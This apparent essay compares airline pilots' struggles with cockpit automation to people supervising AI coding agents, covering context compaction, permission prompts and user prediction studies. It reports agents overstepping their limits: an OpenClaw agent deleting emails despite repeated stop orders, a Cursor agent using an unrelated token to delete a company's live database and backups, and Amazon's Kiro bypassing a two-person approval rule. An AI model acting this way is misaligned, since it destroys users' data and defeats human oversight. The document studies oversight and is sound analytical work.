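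Anthropic published its explanation around 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. Each change affected different users on different dates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and at first could not reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users felt "gaslit" by an early response implying that nothing was wrong.

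Users had some evidence of their own. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found, according to InfoQ, that Claude Code had moved from studying the code first towards editing it first, and was reasoning less. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she reported match those it describes. InfoQ also relays complaints about a change of model that the postmortem does not cover. Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than users expect, and only the detailed logs show it.

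Like pilots, these users noticed from the system's behaviour that something had changed. A pilot who suspects a change can check the mode label, and a Claude Code user could check the effort setting. But no setting showed the bug or the new instruction, because neither was a named mode, so knowing every item in the menu would not have helped.

Aircraft makers change their automation too, as Airbus did after the Bangalore crash. But airlines install the new version on the ground and get revised manuals, and the automation's rules don't change during a flight. A programmer may work with an agent on a project for weeks while the agent's maker changes its defaults and standing instructions several times.

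Anthropic promised to test every change to those instructions more widely, slow its releases, and have more staff use the same version as the public. It also opened an account on X to explain its product decisions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ made a simpler request, that Anthropic tell users whenever the instructions change.

### When the context fills up

An agent's behaviour can also change during a long task without anyone changing the software. When the context nears its maximum length, many harnesses have a model replace the older text with a summary, a process called context compaction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists compaction among the improvements that help GPT-5.2-Codex with long tasks.

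Compaction is like an aircraft reaching its target altitude, in that the system responds when a quantity reaches a preset level. The permission mode stays the same, but the summary has to omit things and may omit an instruction. Suppose the shop owner starts a long session by asking the agent to show every price change before making it. Hours later, that request is one sentence among tens of thousands of words about files and tests. The summary lists the files and the test results but reduces the request to a remark that the owner cares about prices. The agent then starts changing prices without showing the changes first, so the owner sees it switch from proposing to acting although no setting has changed.

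Something like this may have happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, in February 2026. Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through a messaging app. According to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue told the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes told it to stop three times, the last in capitals. It carried on until Yue ran to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

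Yue blamed compaction. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* gives a similar explanation, in which the agent kept only a vague trace of the order. If so, the OECD's description of an agent that ignored a rule is slightly wrong, because the rule was no longer in the agent's context.

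The explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's diagnosis, which nobody seems to have checked independently. The larger inbox also made the run longer, which gave the model more chances to disregard an instruction it still had, as other agents have done. The text of the summary would show whether the instruction was still there.

Compaction is also a poor explanation for the three minutes of deletions after 6:00 p.m., though it probably explains why the deletions began. The orders to stop were the newest text in the conversation, and compaction mainly removes the oldest. The harness may have held the orders back until the agent finished a series of commands, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

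According to Tom's Hardware, the contents of OpenClaw's memory file effectively survive compaction, and the agent wrote to that file itself after the incident. A user who knows this can put standing instructions there at the start.

### Would a notice be enough?

In several of these cases, the obvious remedy is to tell the user that something has changed, but the user may still miss it. Airliners show each new mode on the flight mode annunciator, usually a strip along the top of the main display, and pilots still miss many of the changes.

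The most detailed evidence comes from a simulator study that Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers, all Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment tracked their eyes. An experimenter played the other pilot. The researchers introduced events such as a late change of runway and a new cruising altitude, and after the flight they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

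*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots spent 2.5% of the time looking at the mode annunciations, or about a minute and a half of the hour. Their glances at the annunciations lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. They preferred to watch altitude, speed and other direct readings of what the aircraft was doing. Two other simulator studies in Sarter's review found higher shares, 4.7% and about 12%, though the 12% figure counts the time when at least one of two pilots was looking.

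Three times during the flight, the researchers made the display show a mode that was wrong for the situation. Between ten and twelve of the twenty pilots looked at it each time, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and only once. A sceptic could reply that the false label did not affect the aircraft, so a pilot who trusted the altitude and speed had no real problem to notice.

The change of cruising altitude answers that objection because the mode here was real. When a pilot entered the new altitude, the automation switched to a mode called VNAV ALT, which keeps the aircraft level past the planned descent point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the twenty pilots had the correct mode in time. Nine of the other sixteen had looked at the VNAV ALT label and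 done nothing. Many of those who missed the descent were surprised that the aircraft had not started down.

A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven who apparently never looked at it, but the nine who did look needed a different kind of help. Some may have glanced at the letters without registering them, and others may have read them correctly without knowing what that mode would do. Mumaw and Billman consider both explanations possible, and eye-tracking alone cannot distinguish between them.

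Making the label more conspicuous has had limited success. Boeing's displays briefly draw a green box around a new mode, but Rosenkrans quotes Boeing researchers who found that pilots miss 30–40% of these changes. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced each change normally, yet eleven of the twelve pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

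Uncommanded mode changes may not be especially easy to miss. Björklund and colleagues, whose 2006 study Sarter summarises, recorded 418 mode changes on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. Pilots never looked at the label for about 40% of them, and whether a pilot or the automation had caused the change made no significant difference. The consequences still differ, because a pilot who has just ordered a mode knows what to expect without reading the label, while the label may be the only early sign of a mode that nobody ordered.

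Agent users have had at least one comparable set of notices, about Claude Code's effort setting. Most users kept the lower default after the notices appeared. Some may have preferred faster answers or not cared, so this doesn't prove that they overlooked the notices. But the complaints continued, so announcing the change was not enough to solve the problem.

The cockpit finding seems to apply most strongly when a transition affects the quality of an agent's work. Pilots can sometimes neglect the mode label because they can check exact readings of height and speed. An agent's user has only the work itself, which varies between runs even when nothing has changed. If Anthropic could not at first distinguish the effects of its own changes from ordinary variation, a single user is unlikely to do so without a notice.

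The finding applies less well to the fallback from auto mode. The harness pauses the work until somebody answers, which a label on a flight display can't do, so the user may misjudge the request but can't simply miss it. The evidence on agents is also thinner. It consists of complaints, company reports and single incidents, none of which shows how often users miss a transition.

Compaction is closest to the case of the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing. A message that the harness had compacted the conversation would have helped only if Yue had known that compaction can remove an order to wait, and had repeated the order before the agent's next command.

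## Does automation add work at the busiest moments?

Noticing a mode change takes attention, and pilots have the least to spare during departures and approaches. Wiener thought automation could make those periods even busier. He used the phrase "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce work in quiet periods but add to it in busy ones. Researchers never settled whether glass cockpits increased pilots' total workload, but there is good evidence that they moved some of it to busy periods. AI agents also shift people's work from doing tasks to approving and reviewing them, though most of that work can wait until the supervisor is ready.

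### What Wiener's pilots reported

Wiener set out the idea in his study of Boeing 757 crews. In 1986 and again in 1987, volunteers from two airlines rated how far they agreed with 36 statements about the aircraft. By the second round, their median experience on the 757 was 1,100 hours, according to *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, a later survey by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward that repeated some of the statements. Sarter and Woods report that about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them.

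*Workload in the Glass Cockpit* (Roscoe, 1992) reports that more than 90% of the pilots considered the new displays a big step forward, but about half said that the automation did not reduce their workload. Wiener accordingly writes in his conference summary that workload may rise or fall. He is more definite that pilots flying near airports had less time to look outside.

Roscoe, a doctor who advised Britannia Airways, distrusted the result on workload. The questionnaire had asked pilots whether they agreed that "automation does not reduce total workload since there is more to monitor now". The statement includes a reason to agree with it, which probably led some pilots to do so. In Britannia's own measurements, twelve of its pilots rated their workload on a ten-point scale, first in the older Boeing 737-200 and then in the 767, which has nearly the same cockpit as the 757. An observer in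 the cockpit also rated it, and the researchers recorded heart rates. Over 73 flights, workload was almost always lower in the 767.

Roscoe's other findings support Wiener more. Britannia also interviewed 37 pilots who had flown the 767 for at least a year, and 32 said that at first they had often found it more work than the 737, especially just before and during departure. This usually lasted about six months. The automation also shifted work from one pilot to the other. On a departure flown by hand, the pilot at the controls had less to do in the 767 than in the 737, but the other pilot had more because they had to keep entering new selections.

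The disagreement was still unresolved a decade after Wiener's report. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) describes pilots as evenly divided and reports that many remarked, "I've never been so busy in my life." It also cites a simulator experiment in which some crews flew a DC-9 and others flew its glass-cockpit descendant, the MD-88, through the same scenario. The MD-88 crews reported slightly more work.

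Part of the trouble may be that automation takes work to set up, which matters more on short flights. Wiener and colleagues mention that in 1997 the FAA stopped Mesa Airlines from flying between Fort Worth and Houston because it worried about how much work the automation would create on such a short trip. A DC-9 pilot wrote to a trade magazine that he could "program" his own aircraft for that route in ten seconds.

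The claim about clumsy automation concerns flights on which the plan changes, so an average over many ordinary flights, like Britannia's, cannot really test it.

### A late change of runway

At a large airport, controllers sometimes assign an arriving aircraft a different runway to fit it into the traffic. The crew has usually programmed the flight management system with the expected runway and the route to it much earlier in the flight, which saves work on the approach. If the runway changes, the crew loses much of that preparation and has to repeat it with less time.

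De Winter (2015), in *Workload management in a 2-man flight deck*, goes through the steps for a change of take-off runway while the aircraft is taxiing. One pilot is steering, and the other is supposed to be guiding and checking. The second pilot confirms the new taxi route and then has to stop checking in order to:

- change the departure route in the flight management system
- find the new chart and compare it with the route
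- recalculate the take-off performance and enter the results.

The pilot who is steering must then check these entries and brief the new departure. De Winter, an airline captain, notes that some operators deal with this by stopping the aircraft until the crew have finished.

A crew on approach has a similar amount to do and cannot stop. De Winter advises controllers not to change the landing runway once an aircraft on a straight-in approach has less than 20 nautical miles to fly. At an average of 180 knots, that distance takes a little under seven minutes. Some aircraft let the crew prepare a second route during the cruise and activate it with a few keystrokes, which moves the work to a quiet period. But the crew has to guess which runway they might be switched to, and according to De Winter they often use the second route for something else, such as the next flight.

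Pilots can report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). ASRS's *Air Carrier In-Close Approach Change (ICAC) Events* (2007) reviewed 313 reports since 1996 in which a change of runway, approach or arrival route led to an incident. Los Angeles accounted for 110 of them.

In one case, a crew bound for Los Angeles could not load their arrival route without choosing a runway, although no controller had assigned one yet. The captain chose 25R because he had landed there a few days earlier. Near the airport, a controller told them to expect 24R instead. The first officer changed the runway in the system, but the path to 25R remained. The captain found the mistake about a minute later, around when the controller asked why they seemed to be heading for 25R.

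Another crew landed on the wrong runway at Dallas/Fort Worth. The pilot not flying had been reprogramming the system, talking on the radio and dealing with a broken speed knob, and did not look outside until it was too late.

Several pilots in these reports describe the same sequence, in which a few words from a controller led to a minute or more of typing and checking close to the ground. The automation was not always at fault. At Orlando, a captain lost track of the aircraft's position after a last-minute switch and set too low an altitude. The reports also cannot be used to estimate how often late changes cause trouble, because ASRS picked only changes that had ended in an incident.

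The crash of an American Airlines 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 also followed a change of runway. According to Wiener and colleagues, the crew accepted the change without a clear idea of their position or plan for the approach. They then relied too heavily on the automation when flying by hand with basic instruments would have been enough.

### Why the work piles up

Woods thought this pattern extended well beyond runways. He wrote the opening chapter of Sarter and Woods's 1993 report alone, and observed there that work in cockpits, operating theatres and control rooms alternates between quieter periods, when people largely set their own pace, and busy ones, when events set it. Much new technology makes extra demands on its users, and he claimed that these "tend to congregate at the higher tempo or higher criticality periods".

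Woods and Sarter later explained this with what they called the escalation principle. The more trouble there is, or the faster things are happening, the more people have to monitor, find out and tell one another. If they do this through a computer, any awkwardness in using it hinders them most at those times. A thirty-second entry hardly matters in the cruise, but on an approach a crew may have to make several while descending, talking to a controller and looking for other aircraft.

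In Sarter and Woods's survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots, 54 of the reported problems involved the flight management system rejecting something the pilot had typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and each required its own format for some entries, such as a new altitude limit on the approach. The error message, "Invalid Entry", did not help pilots find the right format. Pilots were often short of time when this happened, which made it more than an irritation, and in some cases they broke an altitude limit.

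The escalation principle predicts when automation will add work, not whether it adds more than it saves. It is compatible with Roscoe's measurements, because a 767 could be easier to fly on nearly every trip and still be harder on the few when a controller changed the runway late. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* extends the concern to nuclear plants, space stations and surgery, where extra work at the busiest moments could exceed what people can handle.

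### From doing to approving

With an agent, the shop owner no longer has to search files or write code, but may have to approve commands and review the result. Anthropic notes that approving commands can mean making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans but click through prompts. This seems plausible, since a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while the user is still thinking about what the task requires. But users also reject plans to ask for better ones, and most permission prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, so even an attentive user might approve 97% of them.

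Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), so most of them were recognisable as dangerous.

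The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Clumsy automation in the cockpit gives pilots too much to do in too little time, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so repetition probably matters more here than time pressure. After fifty harmless requests, people seem to expect the next one to be harmless too.

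These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic sells Claude Code and, as with its figures on users' settings, was arguing for auto mode. The testers were working on code that was not their own and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when the command would appear. If testers who click quickly were more likely to get past fifty prompts, some of the decline would come from who was left rather than from the effect of the prompts.

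Manual approval sometimes fails on real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Flagged sessions are unusual and a model graded them, so this is not an estimate of how often approval fails in general.

A small calculation shows why the 97% approval rate cannot settle the question. If one prompt in every 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and users catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, they reject an average of 0.136 dangerous commands per 1,000 prompts. They reject 30 prompts per 1,000 in total, so only about one rejection in 220 concerns a dangerous command. Users reject the rest for other reasons.

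Suppose the same users began to catch every dangerous command and changed nothing else. They would reject about 31 prompts in 1,000 instead of 30, and the approval rate would fall from 97% to 96.9%. A company that watched only the approval rate would barely notice that its users had gone from missing most dangerous commands to missing none. The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but any small number gives a similar result.

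### What experienced users do instead

Many people eventually stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

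Anthropic interpreted this as people shifting from checking every action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is closer to how a pilot supervises an autopilot, and it may be a better use of attention than reading a long series of approval prompts.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Someone asked to approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where it goes wrong more often. An interruption shows that a user noticed something, but not how many problems they missed.

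Pilots with more experience of automation also felt more at ease with it, according to 562 usable replies that Hutchins and colleagues received from 757 and 767 pilots in 1998. Roscoe's pilots found the 767 easier after six months. Neither result shows that pilots had become better at catching the automation's rare mistakes.

### Does the total fall or only move?

An agent saves its supervisor no time if reviewing its work takes as long as doing it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI saves programmers time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards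 they believed it had saved 20%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for answers and reviewing them. The total time they spent working had grown without their noticing.

That result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 did much less on their own than current agents do. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither figure was precise enough to rule out no change. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had kept tasks out of the study that they did not want to do without AI, and those were likely to be the ones where it helped most. Some also worked on other things while their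 agents ran, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

The total has therefore probably fallen since the first trial, at least for programmers. But agents can also produce more for people to check. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), though teams that choose auto mode may differ from others in ways that affect this number. If a colleague has to review each of those requests, some of the time one person saves becomes work for another, much as it did between Britannia's two pilots.

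The work can also arrive all at once. Nuro, one of the companies Anthropic cites, runs research agents overnight so that finished pull requests are ready for review by morning. Its engineers then start the day with many changes they did not see being made. This resembles clumsy automation in one respect, because the agents create no work for the engineers overnight and a lot in the morning. But delaying the review does not make the changes more dangerous.

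### Work that can wait and work that cannot

The most important difference between supervising AI agents and supervising cockpit automation is whether the supervisor can wait. In Woods's terms, reviewing a pull request is normally self-paced, because the supervisor decides when to start and how long to take. An approach to land is event-driven. The aircraft keeps moving whatever the crew are doing, so they can't put off dealing with a runway change for long.

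An agent waiting for approval is more like De Winter's taxiing aircraft, which can stop while the crew sort out the new runway. The supervisor can read the command, look up what it does and ask the agent to explain it. If the review goes badly, the likely cause is boredom, impatience or a deadline someone else set.

The comparison holds only while the agent stops. Wang and colleagues point out that giving an agent more autonomy means more time passes between the points where a person is involved, and the agent can act on files, accounts and other people during that time. They found incidents involving highly autonomous agents in which nobody could undo what the agent had done. An agent can also do a great deal in a short time.

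In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that an agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it ran into a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same place.

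At Bangalore, the crew had 24 seconds between naming the mode and hitting the ground, and they were at least looking at their instruments. Someone watching the agent's output would have had at most nine seconds to read the command, understand that it applied to the live database and press stop. The time available could have been shorter still, because a deletion may be impossible to stop once the cloud provider has received the request.

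Someone supervising an agent can work at their own pace for weeks and then have no time to react. A pilot on approach knows the next few minutes will be busy and can prepare for them. PocketOS had no such warning, because the task was routine and was not supposed to touch live data.

After a failure like this, the repair work is event-driven, so the people doing it cannot choose a convenient time. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 outage in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Before Railway recovered PocketOS's data, Crane spent hours helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect their cars.

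## Can supervisors predict what the system will do next?

Someone who may have only seconds to stop a system needs to know beforehand what it is likely to do. Airline pilots predict their automation fairly well on routine flights but badly in unusual situations, and they often do not realise that their understanding has gaps. Newer and more scattered research on language models suggests that people can foresee a model's general tendencies but misjudge which tasks it will get right. Supervising agents also requires a different kind of prediction, because the same request can lead to different actions.

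### A flight designed to expose gaps

Pilots can report in a survey only the confusion they are aware of, so Sarter and Woods designed a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around situations that would expose gaps in a pilot's knowledge. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it and had no glass-cockpit experience.

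Each flight lasted about an hour. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer behind them triggered failures and recorded what the pilot did. In quiet moments, the researchers asked the pilot what the automation would do next or how to handle some event. They told the pilots not to hurry, so a real departure or approach would have been harder.

Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The group did much worse on other questions:

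| Question | Correct answers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| How do you abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on? | 4 |
| Which two main mode labels appear during the take-off roll? | 5 |
| At what height does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 |
| What are the three ways to leave approach mode? | 3 |
| What happens if you demand too steep a climb in vertical speed mode? | 9 |

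During a 737's take-off, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to take-off power. Below 64 knots, it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so a pilot who wants to stop has to disconnect it. Of 20 pilots, 16 said they would pull back the levers, reverse the thrust and brake, and did not mention the autothrottle. The other four disconnected it at once, though one of them thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

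Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to advance would be ready to hold them. Still, a pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them move, a cue that the A320's fixed levers do not provide.

The two labels in the table show which of these phases the autothrottle is in. "N1" means it is moving the levers to take-off power, and "THR HOLD" means the pilot can now move them freely. Five pilots expected both labels, twelve expected only one, and three expected neither. Only one pilot could predict the entire sequence of labels. Pilots who don't know which label to expect are unlikely to notice a wrong one, which may partly explain why so many pilots in the later eye-tracking study looked at wrong labels without reacting.

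Approach mode steers the aircraft down two radio beams to the runway. Sarter and Woods asked pilots how they would leave it if a controller told them to change heading and altitude immediately because of other traffic. A pilot could press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune a radio. Seven pilots did not know any of these methods. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. Six pilots would have pressed the approach button a second time, which has no effect. Five thought it was enough to switch off either the autopilot or the flight directors, a mistake much like the one at Bangalore, where one flight director stayed on. Knowing one working method is enough if the pilot tries it first, but with another aircraft close by, there may be no time for a second attempt.

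Later, at about 3,000 feet, the glideslope (the beam that marks the descent path) failed, and its indicator and the flight director's bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. An airliner on a normal approach reaches the runway from 3,000 feet in about four minutes. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that making a symbol disappear is a poor way to report a fault.

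### Why flying did not correct the mistakes

The sixteen pilots left out the autothrottle for two different reasons. Sarter and Woods judged that thirteen of the twenty pilots in the study did not understand how it behaves during take-off. The other three understood it but did not use what they knew when asked how to stop. This is inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not apply when they are needed. In training, an explanation could help the thirteen, but the other three already know the facts and need practice in recognising when to use them.

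A pilot can fly a 737 for 1,000 hours and still be wrong about its autothrottle, because hardly any flight tests the belief. Pilots rarely abandon a take-off, and if they do so above 64 knots, pulling back the levers works. Pilots also tend to use a few methods they understand and avoid the rest, which is sensible but leaves their mistakes uncorrected. When an unusual situation does arise, the pilot may get through it without discovering a mistaken belief if the displays are opaque.

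The results fit this account, since experience helped mostly with things that come up on ordinary flights. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target but forgot to switch on the mode that would follow it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. None of the trainees could say what happens when a pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, and neither could five of the experienced pilots. Six trainees are too few for a precise comparison, but the experienced pilots' mistakes show that flying the aircraft had not eliminated such mistakes.

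One pilot said after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that such overconfidence was common, because the twenty pilots had more trouble than one would expect from earlier surveys. But different pilots had filled in those surveys, so it would have been a better test to ask the twenty to rate their own understanding before the flight.

A larger study supports the doubts about experience. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of automation doing something unexpected and asked them why it had happened. Each pilot explained three of five events, and 178 questionnaires were complete enough to use. The share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations varied widely:

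- 83% for an aircraft that overshot a radio beam after a sharp turn
- 49% for one that kept climbing because it had already begun to capture its old target altitude when the pilot entered a new one
- 48% for one that would not turn immediately after take-off
- 29% for one that failed to join the approach to a new runway
- 21% for one that missed a height limit during a programmed descent.

A pilot flying by hand could also overshoot the beam, which probably explains why most pilots understood that event. The last two events depend on how the flight management computer stores and uses data that pilots cannot easily see. The captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100, but Mauro and colleagues found no relationship between experience and the quality of the explanations. Explaining an event is in one way easier than predicting it, because the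 pilot already knows what happened. But some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft a given pilot flew.

### Is "mode awareness" an explanation?

Sarter and Woods wrote that the underlying reason for the problems pilots had in their simulator "seems to be a lack of mode awareness". But they define mode awareness to include anticipating the automation, so this is close to saying that the pilots failed to anticipate it because they couldn't.

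Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to this kind of explanation in general. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation because it usually works. If an investigator says that a crew missed a fault because they were complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the fault, the explanation is circular.

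Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nobody can prove concepts such as complacency wrong. If missing a fault proves that a crew was complacent, and catching it proves that they weren't, no result could count against the idea. They added that researchers apply such concepts to situations the concepts were never meant to describe. They wanted the field to rely less on states of mind that researchers can only infer, and more on what people do.

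Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three concepts: situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you and what will happen next), mental workload, and trust in automation. They argued that all three are distinct from performance, are supported by a large body of experiments, and can be measured through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings. They also rejected the claim that these concepts could not be proved wrong. They traced the criticism to a 2002 paper by Dekker and Woods. On that account, Woods, one of the two researchers who had popularised mode awareness, had also helped start the criticism of closely related concepts.

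The argument continues. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, call the 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked". They cite a review by Endsley of 243 studies, in which 89% of those using objective measures of situation awareness found that it predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. They also mention a rival analysis that found a weak link, and reject it. Endsley is not a neutral judge here, having written the review. But if the figure is right, it answers the charge that situation awareness is merely another name for performing well, since the correlation would then be close to 1. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance, which is what one might expect if situation awareness is real but only one of several things that affect performance.

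The simulator results hold whichever side is right, because anyone can check the pilots' answers against the way the autothrottle works. Sixteen of twenty pilots left out a step that the aircraft requires. The claim about faulty mental models is more specific and easier to test than the claim about mode awareness. If a pilot answers wrongly because they don't know a fact about 64 knots, then telling them that fact should fix the answer. "Mode awareness" is a reasonable name for how well people answer such questions, but it doesn't explain why they answer badly.

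The criticism that a concept has been stretched too far is the most relevant to AI agents, because nobody developed mode awareness with language models in mind. Findings about pilots suggest what to look for, but only studies of people who use language models can show whether it occurs among them.

### Guessing what a language model can do

People usually judge what a colleague can do from a few examples. They assume that someone who can fix a difficult database fault can also correct a spelling mistake. This works because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. An early study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected the same of AI systems, and kept expecting it after seeing evidence to the contrary.

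Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge whether a respondent will get one question right after learning whether it got another right. They collected about 19,000 examples of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. The judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict them, but the language models did not always succeed where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers encouraged people to trust them on questions they would get wrong.

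*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarizes the same study as finding that people predicted well when they thought about a human respondent and poorly when they thought about a language model. The models in that study are now several generations old. Newer ones fail less often, and people have had more practice with them, so the mismatch between people's predictions and the models' behavior has probably changed in size, but it is less clear that the way people make those predictions has changed.

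More recent work suggests that people are better at predicting a model's manner than whether it will succeed. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support, then predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these predictions with patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to each trait. For empathy, the correlation was 0.68, so people had a good idea of which instructions would produce a warmer chatbot. Their predictions also missed in a consistent direction, however, and the activity measured inside the model may not match what a user would notice in conversation.

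Seeing a model's work can also increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people answered questions before and after getting help from a language model.

| What people saw | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 63% → 69% | 67% → 78% |
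| Its answer and its stated confidence | 62% → 70% | 69% → 85% |

The model's answers helped, but in both groups the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy more than doubled. A supervisor in that position would check less than they should, even if the help had made them better at the task.

Supervisors of agents must also predict how much an agent will do in response to an instruction. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people tried two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on simple tasks and mostly managed to complete them. But some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time. The agent treated the first step as the whole task, and the users felt stuck. Many came to feel that everything depended on getting the first request right. The study was small, with 9 to 13 people for each combination of task and agent, and both products have since changed. The mistake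 closely resembles one in the 737 simulator, where the system also interpreted a reasonable instruction by a rule the person did not know. Eight pilots engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

### Learning from conversations that went well

Pilots kept faulty beliefs partly because they got poor feedback, and users of agents may have the same problem. *GAUGE* (2026) tested whether people can tell from a conversation that an agent has done its job. Three people independently read 150 transcripts of agents handling tasks for simulated users and rated how satisfying each conversation was on a seven-point scale. The researchers separately checked whether the agent had completed the task.

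Of the conversations that raters found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A satisfying conversation was therefore no more likely than average to have succeeded. When the researchers deliberately made an agent worse, its success rate fell sharply while satisfaction stayed about the same. One transcript that stopped in the middle of the task got the highest human rating of all the degraded versions.

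The raters were reading about somebody else's task. A real customer would eventually notice that a refund had not arrived, and the shop owner would learn from angry emails that the checkout page still rejected postcodes. But that feedback comes late and may be hard to connect to a particular conversation. Until then, the owner wrongly believes that the agent can fix checkout pages.

### Does it help to know how the system works?

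When supervisors predict a system's behavior poorly, designers often respond by explaining the system better. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with an AI writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight* and got a result they did not expect.

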